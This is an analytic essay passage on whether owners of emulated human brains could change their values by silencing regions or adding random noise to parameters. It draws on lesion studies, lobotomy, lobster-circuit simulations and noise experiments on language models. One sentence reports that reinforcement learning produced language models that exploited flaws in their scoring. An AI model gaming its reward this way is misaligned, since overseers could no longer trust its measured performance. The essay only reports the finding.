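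Six patients is a very small sample, but the finding has held up much better than the one about oxytocin and trust. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other patient studies with similar results, although some of those patients had dementia or head injuries that probably damaged more than this region.

The change is also fairly narrow. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of human lesion studies, these patients usually judge dilemmas about things like tax fraud as other people do. They differ when deciding whether to seriously injure someone with their own hands. But they also tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect intentions, so they have trouble judging failed attempts to do harm and accidental harm. An emulation with this edit would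 therefore be poorly suited to deciding disciplinary cases.

Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage are more willing than healthy people to endorse pushing someone in the footbridge dilemma. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that they also reject more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Citalopram, which raises serotonin, had roughly the reverse effect on healthy volunteers, who became less willing to endorse pushing and accepted more unfair offers. An employer who silenced this region in an emulated manager to make it more willing to accept hard trade-offs might also make it quick to punish a bad offer at its own expense. The same article warns that the moral dilemmas were hypothetical, while the ultimatum game involved real money, so we don't know whether these patients would actually push anyone.

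Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues compared 28 patients with ventromedial damage to 21 patients with lesions elsewhere and a healthy group in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*. They found that ventromedial damage also impaired the ability to learn which choices reward other people.

Damage in a different place can push moral judgement in the opposite direction. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. The patients approved of sacrificing one person for several significantly less often than healthy people did, and their skin showed stronger signs of emotional arousal. A similar edit would let an employer make an emulated worker less willing to accept such sacrifices, but the worker would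 be unable to remember a morning meeting by the afternoon, because people use the hippocampus to form new memories of events.

### Lesions, crime and the patients nobody reports

Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, gathered published cases of previously normal people who began committing crimes after brain damage. In 17 cases the lesion clearly came first. In another 23 the order was implied but not definite, according to the Harvard Gazette (2017). The lesions were in many different places, but the team argued that they all belonged to one network, which healthy people use in moral decisions.

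These 17 cases are a biased sample, because nobody publishes an article about a person who has a stroke in the same spot and remains law-abiding. The neuropsychologist Huw Williams and the psychiatrist Seena Fazel both made this objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study investigating brain lesions and criminal behaviour*. The 17 criminals could equally have come from 20 people with such lesions or from 20,000. Michael Fox, one of Darby's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette that the researchers did not yet know how well the approach predicts behaviour.

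An employer considering an ablation wants to know how often a lesion in a given place changes people, but collections of cases show where the lesions are in people who changed. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) covers brain lesions linked to aggression. Of the 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour, 25 (83%) were in one group, whose lesions were related to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. That percentage is not the risk of becoming a criminal after such a lesion, because the collection contained only aggressive people. Even among these aggressive people, 22 of the 47 in that group had no reported crimes.

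Broader comparisons suggest a smaller effect. Williams estimated that people are about twice as likely to commit crimes after a brain injury as uninjured people are. The injury probably doesn't cause all of that gap, because people who drive drunk or get into fights are also more likely to hurt their heads, as the psychologist Graeme Fairchild pointed out. Fazel and his colleagues reviewed 35 studies of violence, covering 1,288 participants, and the most common result was no difference in grey matter volume between violent people and comparison groups.

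Luck also affects which changes people notice. *Frontal lobe and religiousness* (Viana, Silva and colleagues, 2009) describes an 84-year-old woman who bruised both frontal lobes in a fall. Two weeks later she had become much more religious and was going to a Spiritist centre every day. Her family noticed, and so did a co-author of the paper who had been her psychotherapist for four months before the fall. If she had lived alone and had no therapist, probably nobody would have recorded the change.

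An emulation's owner would not have this problem, because it could silence the same region in a copy of each of its templates and see all the results, including the dull ones.

### Studies that count everyone

To learn what share of lesions change a value, researchers need to select patients without regard to whether the value changed, and count those in whom it didn't. One way is to start with everyone who had a certain desire before the damage. Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, which covered 129 people who smoked every day when they suffered brain damage. Thirty-four (26%) lost the addiction, meaning that they quit at once without difficulty, never relapsed, and had felt no craving since. Sixty-nine (53%) went on smoking, and the other 26 fitted neither description.

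About a quarter of these people, with lesions in many different places, lost a strong and long-standing desire to smoke. Some might have lost it without the brain damage, since a stroke is frightening and doctors tell stroke patients to quit, and the study had no comparison group of smokers with an equally alarming illness that spared the brain. But fear more often makes people resist cigarettes than stop wanting them, so I would not expect it to explain most of the 34 cases.

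Losing the addiction did not seem to come with extra damage to the mind. Among the patients who took psychological tests, those who had lost the addiction did not differ significantly in intelligence, working memory, verbal comprehension or mood from those who still smoked. Both groups had brain damage, so this doesn't show that the lesions were harmless, but these cases are the closest known human example of a viable edit that removes one desire.

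In *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage*, Jing, Jing and colleagues (2021) contacted 608 patients admitted to their hospital over three years. They recruited 11 smokers whose strokes had damaged the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits, and 20 people with strokes elsewhere. Damage to the dorsal striatum was strongly associated with losing the addiction. But with only 11 such patients, different outcomes in two or three of them would change the result, and the patients were recalling events from months or years before.

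Researchers studying religious belief have used registries, which enrol people because of their injuries and test them regardless of their behaviour. *A neural network for religious fundamentalism derived from patients with brain lesions* (Ferguson, Asp and colleagues, 2023; peer-reviewed version 2024) combined data on 106 American veterans with penetrating head wounds from the Vietnam War and 84 patients from an Iowa registry, most of whom had had strokes or brain surgery. All of them filled in a questionnaire that measures how far a person regards one set of religious teachings as free of error.

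The location of the lesion alone did not predict the scores. The team then looked at which other regions normally work with the damaged area, and a pattern found in one group of patients predicted scores in the other with a correlation of 0.28. That accounts for about 8% of the variation between people, leaving 92% to upbringing, church, family and everything else. The veterans answered the questionnaire 40 years after they were wounded, and the study did not compare their answers with any from before the injury, so those who scored high may have scored high before they were wounded.

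Earlier work on penetrating head injuries fits the idea that frontal damage can strengthen belief. According to *The neurobiology of openness as a personality trait*, patients with ventromedial injuries had higher fundamentalism scores than patients with injuries higher up and further to the side in the frontal lobe, and both groups scored higher than healthy people. Ferguson's team suggest that damage on the right side of the brain makes people worse at noticing when a belief conflicts with something else they know. If so, an ablation could create a conviction by making such conflicts harder to notice.

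ScienceBlog reports that Shan Siddiqi and colleagues asked Vietnam veterans, 40 to 45 years after they had suffered head wounds, how interested they were in politics and how often they followed or discussed it. Damage to some brain circuits was associated with more political involvement, and damage to others with less. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists uncover links between brain damage and how intensely people engage* that this held for conservatives and liberals alike, and that the damage did not necessarily affect which side they were on.

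### The trouble with the maps

Darby's, Joutsa's and Ferguson's teams all used lesion network mapping. A researcher marks a patient's lesion on a standard brain, then uses scans of about 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions are active at the same time as that spot. The researcher repeats this for every patient and combines the results into a map of the network behind the symptom, based on healthy people's connections rather than the patients' own.

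van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the basic method reduces to one multiplication. Let M be a table with a row for each patient that marks the damaged regions, and C the table of connections between regions in healthy people. The map is the sum of the rows of M × C. Since C hardly varies from study to study, lesions scattered widely enough always give nearly the same map, which mostly measures how strongly each region is connected to the brain as a whole. It is a bit like asking which airport has the most flights from 25 scattered towns. The answer is the same big hub whether someone picked the towns for their cheese or for their football clubs.

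Published maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and a disturbed sense of agency correlated with one another at between 0.62 and 0.89, and randomly placed lesions gave similar maps. Of the 102 published maps that the team re-analysed, 78 showed a significant trace of overall connectivity. Variants of the method that also use each patient's symptom score, as Ferguson's did, had a similar weakness.

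This considerably weakens the claim that a particular circuit underlies crime, smoking or fundamentalism. Ferguson's team were impressed that the maps from their two groups of patients correlated at 0.82, but two maps drawn from the same table C could easily agree that well even if religion had nothing to do with it. The counts still stand, such as the 34 of 129 smokers who stopped wanting cigarettes, because they don't depend on the maps. The correlation of 0.28 is harder to dismiss because it uses the patients' own scores, though it may reflect only which broad division of the brain each lesion hit. An employer therefore has no reliable chart of what to silence for a given change of values, and would have to find out by trying.

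### Ablation on purpose

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced the operation later known as lobotomy, and over the next two decades surgeons performed it on tens of thousands of people with severe mental illness. They cut fibres that join the prefrontal cortex to deeper regions such as the thalamus. The equivalent in an emulation would be to set those connections to zero and leave the cells alone.

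Many lobotomy patients became calmer. Some still had their delusions or pain but no longer minded them much, which is a change in what a person cares about. Patients often became apathetic and tactless and lost the ability to plan or start anything, and some had seizures or died from the operation. Hospitals tended to judge the results by whether patients had become easier to look after, so lobotomy could look like a success. An employer who selected edited copies for docility would be using almost the same test, and could easily pick the same kind of edit.

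Modern psychosurgery is much more limited. In a capsulotomy, surgeons make small lesions in a tract between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, usually in people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder that drugs and therapy have failed to relieve. Surgeons have reported that many of these patients improve, but randomised comparisons with a sham operation have been very small. Surgery has one advantage over case reports, because surgeons know how many people had the operation and can test them before and after. But relieving a compulsion in severely ill patients is not good evidence that the same cut would do anything useful to a healthy template.

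Surgeons have also destroyed brain tissue to treat addiction, first in the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Joutsa and colleagues note that later trials of surgery and brain stimulation used several targets, with no agreement on the best one. They used their own map to propose better targets, but van den Heuvel's team think such targets mostly reflect average connectivity and need a thorough reassessment before doctors rely on them.

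### How cleanly a brain comes apart

The number of different values ablation could produce depends partly on how the brain divides its work. An owner could get a distinct edit by ablating each part if each had one job, but if every job were spread over the whole brain, each ablation would make the emulation slightly worse at everything.

In June 2016, Hanson and Rafal Smigrodzki, a critic on the Extropy mailing list, argued about whether anyone could extract a fresh, generic brain from a collection of old, set-in-their-ways emulations (Hanson, 2016, *Critical take on The Age of Em*). Hanson compared the task to getting a general financial program out of dozens of tangled old ones, with only the machine code to work from. Smigrodzki replied that brains, unlike such programs, are modular. His evidence was that a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord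 and still move a limb. He expected that an emulation could keep its most important memories and attitudes and discard the rest.

Hanson answered that one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether a brain runs on a few principles alone or also needs masses of detail. He called the idea that brains would be vastly easier to modify "wishful thinking". Smigrodzki's example does seem to be poor support for his conclusion, because it concerns movement, where signals are on their way out of the brain, and attitudes may be harder to reach.

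The lesion evidence partly supports both Smigrodzki and Hanson. Smigrodzki could cite patients who judge nearly every moral question normally except those about personal violence, or smokers who lost their craving and little else that tests could detect. Hanson could reply that the first group also changed in how they treat unfair offers, intentions and other people's rewards. He could add that Joutsa's and Ferguson's teams found no single location that predicted the change they were looking for, although each study had fewer than 200 patients and could have missed one.

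In a hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect an entire half of the brain, mostly in children with severe epilepsy that starts on one side. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, though they usually have a weak hand and lose half of their field of vision. These outcomes are better evidence for redundancy than for modularity, because the remaining half takes over work that the missing half would normally have done. Where the remaining tissue can compensate, an ablation may not change anything an employer cares about.

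These children also have advantages that an edited adult would lack. The half that surgeons remove was usually diseased already, so the other half had begun to take over its functions before the operation, and a young brain has years to finish adapting. An adult who loses most of the left hemisphere to a stroke usually loses much of their language. A firm that suddenly silenced half of an adult template should expect damage closer to the stroke patient's.

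## Adding random noise to parameters

Silencing part of a brain requires choosing the part, and lesion studies are a poor guide to which part would change a given value. Adding noise to parameters avoids that choice by changing a great many of them at random. No drug or injury does quite the same thing to a living brain, so the evidence comes from the mathematics of models with many parameters, simulations of a small circuit found in lobsters and crabs, and experiments on language models.

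### The procedure

The owner picks an amplitude σ and a group of settings, such as the strengths of all the connections between neurons. For each setting, the computer draws a random number z from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and multiplies the setting by 1 + σz. If σ is 0.1, about two thirds of the settings change by less than 10%, and about one in twenty changes by more than 20%. The altered copy then takes the same tests as an unaltered copy. The owner keeps or deletes the altered copy, and the computer draws new numbers for another try.

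Multiplying each connection's strength by a random factor works better than adding random amounts of the same typical size to every connection, because connections in a brain vary greatly in strength. An amount that made no difference to a strong connection could swamp a weak one, or turn it from excitatory to inhibitory.

These edits take up almost no storage. A computer generates random numbers from a short starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The owner can rebuild any edited copy from the template, the seed and σ. Gan and Isola (2026) rebuilt altered language models this way in *Neural Thickets*. Even for a human brain, which has on the order of a hundred trillion connections, the seeds and σ values for a million edits would fit on a memory stick.

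### Too little noise and too much

Independent random changes tend to cancel out. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 excitatory connections, all equally strong and equally active. If σ is 0.1, its total input changes by only about 0.1%, and probably nobody could detect any effect on behaviour.

Many neurons in the cortex also receive a lot of inhibition, which makes them more sensitive to noise. Suppose a neuron receives 5,000 excitatory connections and 4,900 inhibitory ones, each with a strength of 1. Its net input is 100, the small difference between two large totals. The same noise now typically changes the net input by about 10, or 10%, which could easily alter how often the neuron fires. If σ is 1, the typical change is as large as the net input, so about one such neuron in six ends up with more inhibition than excitation and falls silent, and the brain would probably be unable to hold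 a conversation.

To be useful, the noise must therefore be large enough for a test to detect the change in the target trait, but small enough that the copy can still do its work. For some traits, there may be no amount of noise that meets both conditions.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

To work out how much noise a system can stand, it helps to treat all the random changes together as one step away from the template. The step has a direction and a length, and steps of equal length can have very different effects. If we measure the change in behaviour as an average squared difference from the original, then for small steps

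change in behaviour ≈ ½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + λ₃δ₃² + …)

where δᵢ is the distance moved along direction i and λᵢ is the sensitivity of behaviour to movement in that direction. Each direction is a combination of settings, such as strengthening one set of connections while weakening another. Mathematicians choose the directions so that their effects simply add up. A direction with a large λ is *stiff*, and one with a small λ is *sloppy*.

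Noise of equal amplitude in every setting has no preferred direction, so each δᵢ² averages σ². Suppose λ is 100 in the stiffest direction and falls tenfold from each direction to the next. If σ is 0.1, the stiffest direction contributes ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the expected change, the next contributes 0.05, and the next 0.005. The total is about 0.556, however many more directions continue the pattern, and 90% of it comes from the stiffest direction.

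In this example, the stiffest direction limits how much noise the emulation can tolerate, which leaves the other directions almost unexplored. If the owner removed the noise along the stiffest direction, the expected change would fall to a tenth, and the remaining noise could be made about three times as strong for the same disturbance. Removing the noise along the six stiffest directions would allow noise a thousand times as strong, provided the steps stayed short enough for the formula to hold.

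By chance, about 8% of random draws move less than a tenth of the typical distance along the stiffest direction, and the resulting copies change only about a tenth as much as the average copy. A firm that kept only the copies that still worked would tend to keep these, without needing to know which direction was stiff.

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) tested how common this pattern is in 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, daily rhythms and signalling inside cells. The models had between about ten and more than 200 parameters. All 17 were sloppy, and in 16 of them the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest. In those 16, a step along the sloppiest direction could be over a thousand times as long as a step along the stiffest one and change behaviour by the same amount. The values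 of λ were spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between the directions that mattered and those that didn't.

In many of these models, λ falls less steeply than in the tenfold example. With 50 parameters and a millionfold range, each λ would be about three quarters of the one before. The stiffest direction would then account for about a quarter of the expected change, and the ten stiffest for about 94%. To gain much, the owner would have to find and remove quite a few directions. Leaving a few important parameters alone wouldn't achieve this, because stiff directions often mix many parameters, as Gutenkunst's team found.

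All of these models describe chemistry, and all are far smaller than a brain. The λs also depend on what someone measures, so a direction that is stiff for handwriting might be sloppy for loyalty. Gutenkunst's team counted changes in every kind of molecule in a model, whereas an employer cares about some behaviours much more than others.

### Lobster circuits with very different settings

The best evidence on how much a circuit's settings can vary comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that moves the stomach muscles of lobsters and crabs. Part of it produces the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker, a neuron called LP, and a group of neurons called PY fire in turn. The rhythm is easy to measure, so researchers can tell whether a simulated circuit works.

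In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated a simplified circuit with three cells and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to dominate the receiving cell, and used several versions of each cell. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations. In about 4 million (20%), the cells fired in the right order. They then compared 15 features of the rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) were within the normal range on all 15.

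The circuits that worked were very different from one another. Across them, all but one of the synapses took every strength the team tried. The exception was the connection from LP to PY, which the team tested up to 100 nanosiemens but which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the normal circuits. Neuroscientists use the term *degeneracy* for cases where many different settings produce the same behaviour. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar result for another set of simulated pyloric circuits that behaved much alike. Seven of their 15 parameters covered more than 94% of the allowed range.

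This does not mean that real lobsters vary so much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to question whether nervous systems really are built this loosely. An emulation's owner only needs a circuit with unusual settings to work, whether or not real lobsters vary. A more serious problem is that Prinz's team tried widely spaced combinations rather than making small changes to a working circuit. Their results show that good settings are scattered widely, but give little evidence of how far one working circuit's settings can change before it fails.

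The 20% is also not the chance that a randomly altered brain would work. If a brain needed ten such circuits, and random settings gave each an independent 20% chance of working, all ten would work about once in ten million tries. Small changes to a template should do far better because all of its circuits start out working, but the changes have to leave a great many circuits intact at once.

### Circuits that look alike until disturbed

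Fournier, Alonso and Marder came much closer to adding noise to a template in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025). They made 100 versions of the pyloric circuit with very different settings but similar rhythms. They then changed each version's settings at random, within a limit that ranged from 0 to 100% of the original value. At each limit they drew 1,000 sets of changes and used software trained on hand-labelled examples to classify whether the rhythm survived.

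The share of circuits that still worked fell smoothly as the limit rose. The decline was steeper for some of the 100 versions than for others, although all had started with similar behaviour. Changes to the synapses disrupted every version less than changes to the *intrinsic conductances*, which determine how easily electric currents flow through each cell's own channels.

This comparison may partly reflect the number of settings changed, because each circuit had 27 intrinsic conductances and only seven synaptic ones, and changing more numbers does more damage. However, Fournier's team also changed settings two at a time in two of the circuits. In one, 49% to 58% of the combinations worked for intrinsic pairs, compared with 62% to 94% for synaptic pairs. The other circuit gave a similar result, so the number of settings probably isn't the whole explanation.

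An owner might therefore be able to add more noise to the connections between cells than to the cells' own electrical properties. But every synapse in the pyloric circuit is inhibitory, and Fournier's team note that the result could differ in mainly excitatory circuits. They recommend a similar study of a simulated cortical or hippocampal circuit, which would be much more relevant to an emulated office worker.

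Disturbing a circuit can also reveal differences that its normal behaviour hides. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls these differences "cryptic" and gives the example of injecting current into a circuit's cells to work out how strongly they connect. According to *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026), neurons that behave alike in isolation can respond to the same change in highly variable and unpredictable ways.

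Testing noisy copies only under ordinary conditions can miss important differences between them. Two copies might do equally well in those tests, yet one might stop functioning properly when it is exhausted or when the owner later raises its serotonin. Prinz's team suggested that fewer of their circuits might have qualified if they had also had to work under various neuromodulators. A firm that wants a reliable count of its viable edits would have to test the copies under stress, which takes longer and is presumably more unpleasant for the copies.

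### What the wiring leaves open

An owner could keep every connection in place and add noise only to the properties of the cells and synapses. This could change how the neurons behave, because the pattern of connections alone usually doesn't seem to determine their behavior. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes simulations in which a student network learns to reproduce the activity of a teacher network that has the same wiring but different cell and synapse properties. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's. The abstract of a seminar on the same work, listed by World Wide (2024), adds that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity that the wiring leaves.

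In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found that a wiring diagram is more likely to yield good hypotheses about what a circuit does when its neurons are sparsely connected, as they are in real brains. If so, noise that leaves the wiring alone might change a brain's activity less than the student and teacher networks suggest.

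Degeneracy also affects how the emulation would respond to noise. Its builders would probably have to fit many settings to recordings, because a scan of the wiring doesn't supply them. The fitted settings might be quite unlike the person's own and still produce the same behaviour in every test. The emulation could then be more or less fragile than the person, and a noise edit that made it kinder need not correspond to any change that would make the person kinder.

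### Noise in trained artificial networks

Language models are the only trained networks with billions of parameters to which anyone has added noise. Gan and Isola recently did this to models of up to 32 billion parameters and tested the altered copies on tasks that included maths, coding and chemistry. Larger models had a higher share of copies that beat the original on a given task. Noise did not help an untrained model and did little for the smallest trained ones. Most of the copies that improved at one task got worse at others. Gan and Isola got their best results by having the top 50 copies vote on each answer. In one test on school maths problems, about 19 percentage points of the final score came from fixing the format of answers the original model had already got right, and about 12 from solving problems it had got wrong.

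Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then gave each copy a fixed random preference for some words over others without changing the model's settings. With the same selection and voting, this matched or beat noise throughout the network on most reasoning tasks. On one maths test, a model's score rose from 63.3% to 81.3% with the word preferences and to 74.7% with noise throughout the network. The noise may therefore have mostly changed how the copies expressed their answers, although Dufour's team do not rule out useful variation near the trained settings.

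A related method, the evolution strategy, uses every noisy copy instead of keeping the best ones. It moves the original model's settings towards the changes in copies that scored above average and away from those in copies that scored below it. Qiu, Gan and colleagues reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) that about 30 copies per round were enough for models with billions of parameters. They also found that the models kept behaving reasonably during training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tended to produce models that exploited flaws in the scoring.

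Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) that the original can improve even when every noisy copy is worse. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 800 small Sudoku puzzles, using a noise amplitude of 0.001. For much of the training, all 30 copies in a round scored below the original, but their relative scores still indicated which changes were less harmful. With noise between a quarter and a tenth of that amplitude, some copies beat the original, but the original improved much more slowly because random differences in the scores swamped the useful ones. Too much noise also slowed progress, because the score of a badly damaged copy barely reflected whether its changes were in a good direction.

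Dailey's team derived a formula for the best amplitude for this method:

σ⁴ = 2τ²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …)

Here τ is the random error in the test, and the λs measure how sharply the score curves downwards in each direction. With this amplitude, the average copy's loss is proportional to τ. So if the firm cut the test's error to a quarter, it could use half as much noise and do a quarter of the damage to its copies.

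These results may not carry over to brains. Larger models tolerated noise better, which is encouraging because a brain has far more connections than any of these models. But most of a language model's settings are weights of much the same kind. A brain also has settings for how quickly signals travel, when cells fire and how long channels stay open, and the pyloric circuit coped badly with changes to its cells' own properties. Brains also run continuously, so a slight excess of excitation that a short test would miss could build up into a seizure. And a language model that fails at chemistry can still score well in maths, but a copy that reasons well is useless if it can't sleep or swallow.

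### Moving values and sparing skill

Nobody knows whether noise could change an emulation's values without reducing its skill. Gan and Isola suggest that the models produced by slightly altering a trained model's parameters might include "thickets of personalities", but their experiments measured only performance on tasks.

There is one general reason to hope that noise can change values without ruining skills. Suppose the template is already about as good at its work as small changes could make it. Any small change then reduces its skill by an amount that grows with the square of the change's size, as in the formula for stiff and sloppy directions. But its patience isn't at a maximum, so noise can raise or lower it by an amount proportional to the size of the change. Halving the noise therefore halves the spread in patience but cuts the loss of skill to a quarter.

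This table uses invented numbers for a firm that makes 1,000 noisy copies and keeps the most patient one. It assumes that changes in patience are unrelated to changes in skill.

| Amount of noise | Typical change in patience | Average loss of skill | Gain in patience with a perfect test | Gain in patience if the test has a typical error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 points | 20% | 13 points | 10 points |
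| Half | 2 points | 5% | 6.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Quarter | 1 point | 1.25% | 3.2 points | 1 point |

With a perfect test, a quarter of the full noise gives the firm about 2.6 points of patience for each 1% of skill lost, compared with 0.65 at full noise. With the imperfect test, the advantage mostly disappears (0.8 points against 0.5), because at low noise the copy with the highest score is usually lucky. An owner of emulations could reduce the error by restarting each copy from the same saved state and testing it many times.

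The weak point is the assumption that patience and skill are unrelated. Noise might make a worker more tolerant of boring invoices by making it worse at noticing mistakes in them, in which case the firm's most patient copies would also be its most careless.

To settle this, someone would have to copy one template many times, add noise at several amplitudes, and measure skill and values in each copy. If skill and values changed together at every amplitude, noise would be a poor source of new values. If they varied separately, the owner could look for directions in parameter space that affect values strongly but skill only slightly, and concentrate the noise there.

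Researchers could now run a rough version of this experiment on language models by scoring noisy copies on moral dilemmas and choices about risk as well as maths. They would need a comparison like Dufour's, because a model that just says "yes" more often could look more generous or obedient without any deeper change. Similarly, an emulation that noise had only made blunter could seem to have changed more deeply.

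## Whether edits create values or reweight existing ones

Suppose an edited emulation stops giving money to famine relief. It may still want strangers to be fed, but less than it used to, so it now spends the money on a holiday. That is a change in the *strength* of a value. Or it may no longer think it owes foreigners anything, which is a change in *content*, meaning what or whom the emulation cares about. Its spending would look the same in both cases.

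Edits that change only the strength of existing values could make a population braver or meaner than any group of people alive today, but they couldn't give it a value that nobody had held before.

### Strength and content in a formula

Crockett's team described each volunteer's choices with a formula that weighed money against shocks. A more general version is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where V is how attractive an option is, each x is something the person notices about the option (the pay, say, or the pain it causes a stranger), and each w is how much that consideration counts. An edit that changes the w's changes strength. Content changes if the formula gains or loses a term, or if something new starts to count towards an x, as when a person decides that lobsters feel pain.

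Multiplying every weight w by the same positive number changes no preferences. Suppose money has a weight of 1 and a stranger's pain a weight of −2. A job that pays 5 and causes 2 units of pain scores 5 − 4 = 1, and turning it down scores 0, so the person takes it. If an edit multiplies both weights by 1.5, the job scores 1.5 and the person still takes it. If the edit multiplies only the weight on pain, the job scores 5 − 6 = −1 and the person refuses. So when a neuromodulator edit changes somebody's choices, the circuits behind different considerations must respond to the chemical by different amounts.

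An edit that multiplies the weights of a person's values leaves a weight of zero at zero, so someone wholly indifferent to strangers would remain so. An edit that adds a constant, as a dopamine agonist roughly does, might give weight to something that had none, but the person wouldn't get to choose what.

Nobody has found a list of such weights in a brain. The formula only summarises choices, and real circuits may not represent the w's and x's separately.

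### How much an edit can specify

A global multiplier is a single number. If an owner can tell a thousand settings of it apart, choosing one supplies about 10 bits of information, roughly as much as two letters of the alphabet. That is too little to specify a conviction such as "nobody should eat meat on Fridays in Lent". If an emulation acquired that conviction after such an edit, the details must have come from something the brain already stored or learned afterwards.

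Ablation is similar, because choosing one region out of a thousand also takes about 10 bits. But it can change content by removing some of it. Patients with ventromedial damage who neglect intentions when they judge an accident seem to have lost most of a term from the formula.

Noise is different because it alters billions of numbers, and in principle these changes could encode a new concept or a new object of affection. But the changes are random, and an owner who keeps the best of 1,000 noisy copies again supplies only about 10 bits of information, so the owner has very little control over any new content. Random changes also seem much more likely to blur an existing concept than to build a new one.

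Shulman makes a similar point about evolution in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Shulman, August 19, 2016* (2016), a grantmaker's notes on a discussion of which creatures deserve moral concern. He thinks people too easily say that evolution "favoured" an entire value system without asking what mechanism could encode anything so complex. In his view, evolution mostly selected small adjustments to parameters that feed into values, such as an "increased response to smiling". Much of the content of values then comes from reinforcement and from imitating other people, and imitation seems to be an effective way to learn taboos.

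He also suggests that many things people value for their own sake began as means to something else. A boy who tells the truth because his mother smiles at him may become a man who tells the truth even when people scowl at him. Weakening that man's response to smiles probably wouldn't make him a liar, because his honesty no longer depends on what produced it, but the same change in a newborn might. Evolution's adjustments are in place throughout childhood, while an edit to an emulated adult comes after most of the learning is over, so it may change convictions less than the comparison with evolution suggests.

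### Convictions that seem to appear or vanish

Some of the patients described earlier seem to have gained new values. People with Parkinson's disease took up gambling while taking dopamine agonists, and a woman who bruised her frontal lobes began visiting a Spiritist centre every day. Neither a drug nor a bruise contains any information about casinos or Spiritist doctrine, so the patients must have got the content from their memories or surroundings. The Vietnam veterans with head wounds are a clearer case of a value changing in strength, since the damage was associated with how involved they were in politics and not necessarily with which side they took.

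Losing a conviction doesn't require a change of content either. Suppose a churchgoer's sense of belonging has a score of 6 and his doubts a score of 5. An edit that makes doubts count 30% more raises them to 6.5, and he leaves the church. He has lost his faith, although the edit only gave more weight to doubts he already had. A devout neighbour whose doubts rose from 2 to 2.6 would carry on as before. So the same edit could cause a dramatic conversion in one template and do nothing noticeable in another, without containing anything about religion.

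Psilocybin, the psychedelic drug in magic mushrooms, is a harder case for the distinction. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, asked 255 people who were already planning to take it whether various things were capable of conscious experience. They answered before the experience and two to three months after, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The average for insects rose from 0.85 to 1.38, and for plants from 0.64 to 0.95. Somebody who comes to believe that insects can suffer may start caring about them without caring any more about suffering in general, which is a change of content by the definition above.

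However, the averages rose for all ten items, from other people to rocks and chairs, and seven of the increases were significant. The pattern looks more like a single shift in how readily people see a mind in things than ten new opinions, and that readiness is just the sort of parameter Shulman described. A blunt edit might therefore change whom an emulation cares about by changing what it includes in a category it already uses. A general habit of agreeing more wouldn't easily explain the pattern, because agreement with statements about materialism or dualism barely rose in the same study. But the study had no comparison group, and only about a fifth of the people who first answered these questions answered them every time.

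### The objection from imprecision

The 10-bit limit supports the earlier objection that digital drugs are too imprecise for Bostrom's proposal to give a powerful machine safe goals. For example, wanting people to be happy and wanting them to look happy presumably depend on much the same reward circuits, so a 10-bit adjustment, such as a stronger dopamine signal, can't strengthen one desire without the other.

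An employer may only want an emulated worker to get through more invoices, or to object less to being deleted at the end of the day. People already differ in both respects, so changing the strength of existing values could be enough.

An especially wide range of values could lead an emulation to accept deletion. Shulman pointed out in 2010 that many combinations of values and beliefs would make an emulation willing to sacrifice itself for its group. One emulation might think that a person survives as long as a sufficiently similar copy does. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. Another emulation might fear death but have a soldier's loyalty, and be willing to die any number of times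 if other copies carry on its commitments. A third might want whichever copy does the most good to exist. An edit that weakened fear or strengthened loyalty could make a template accept deletion if it was already close to doing so.

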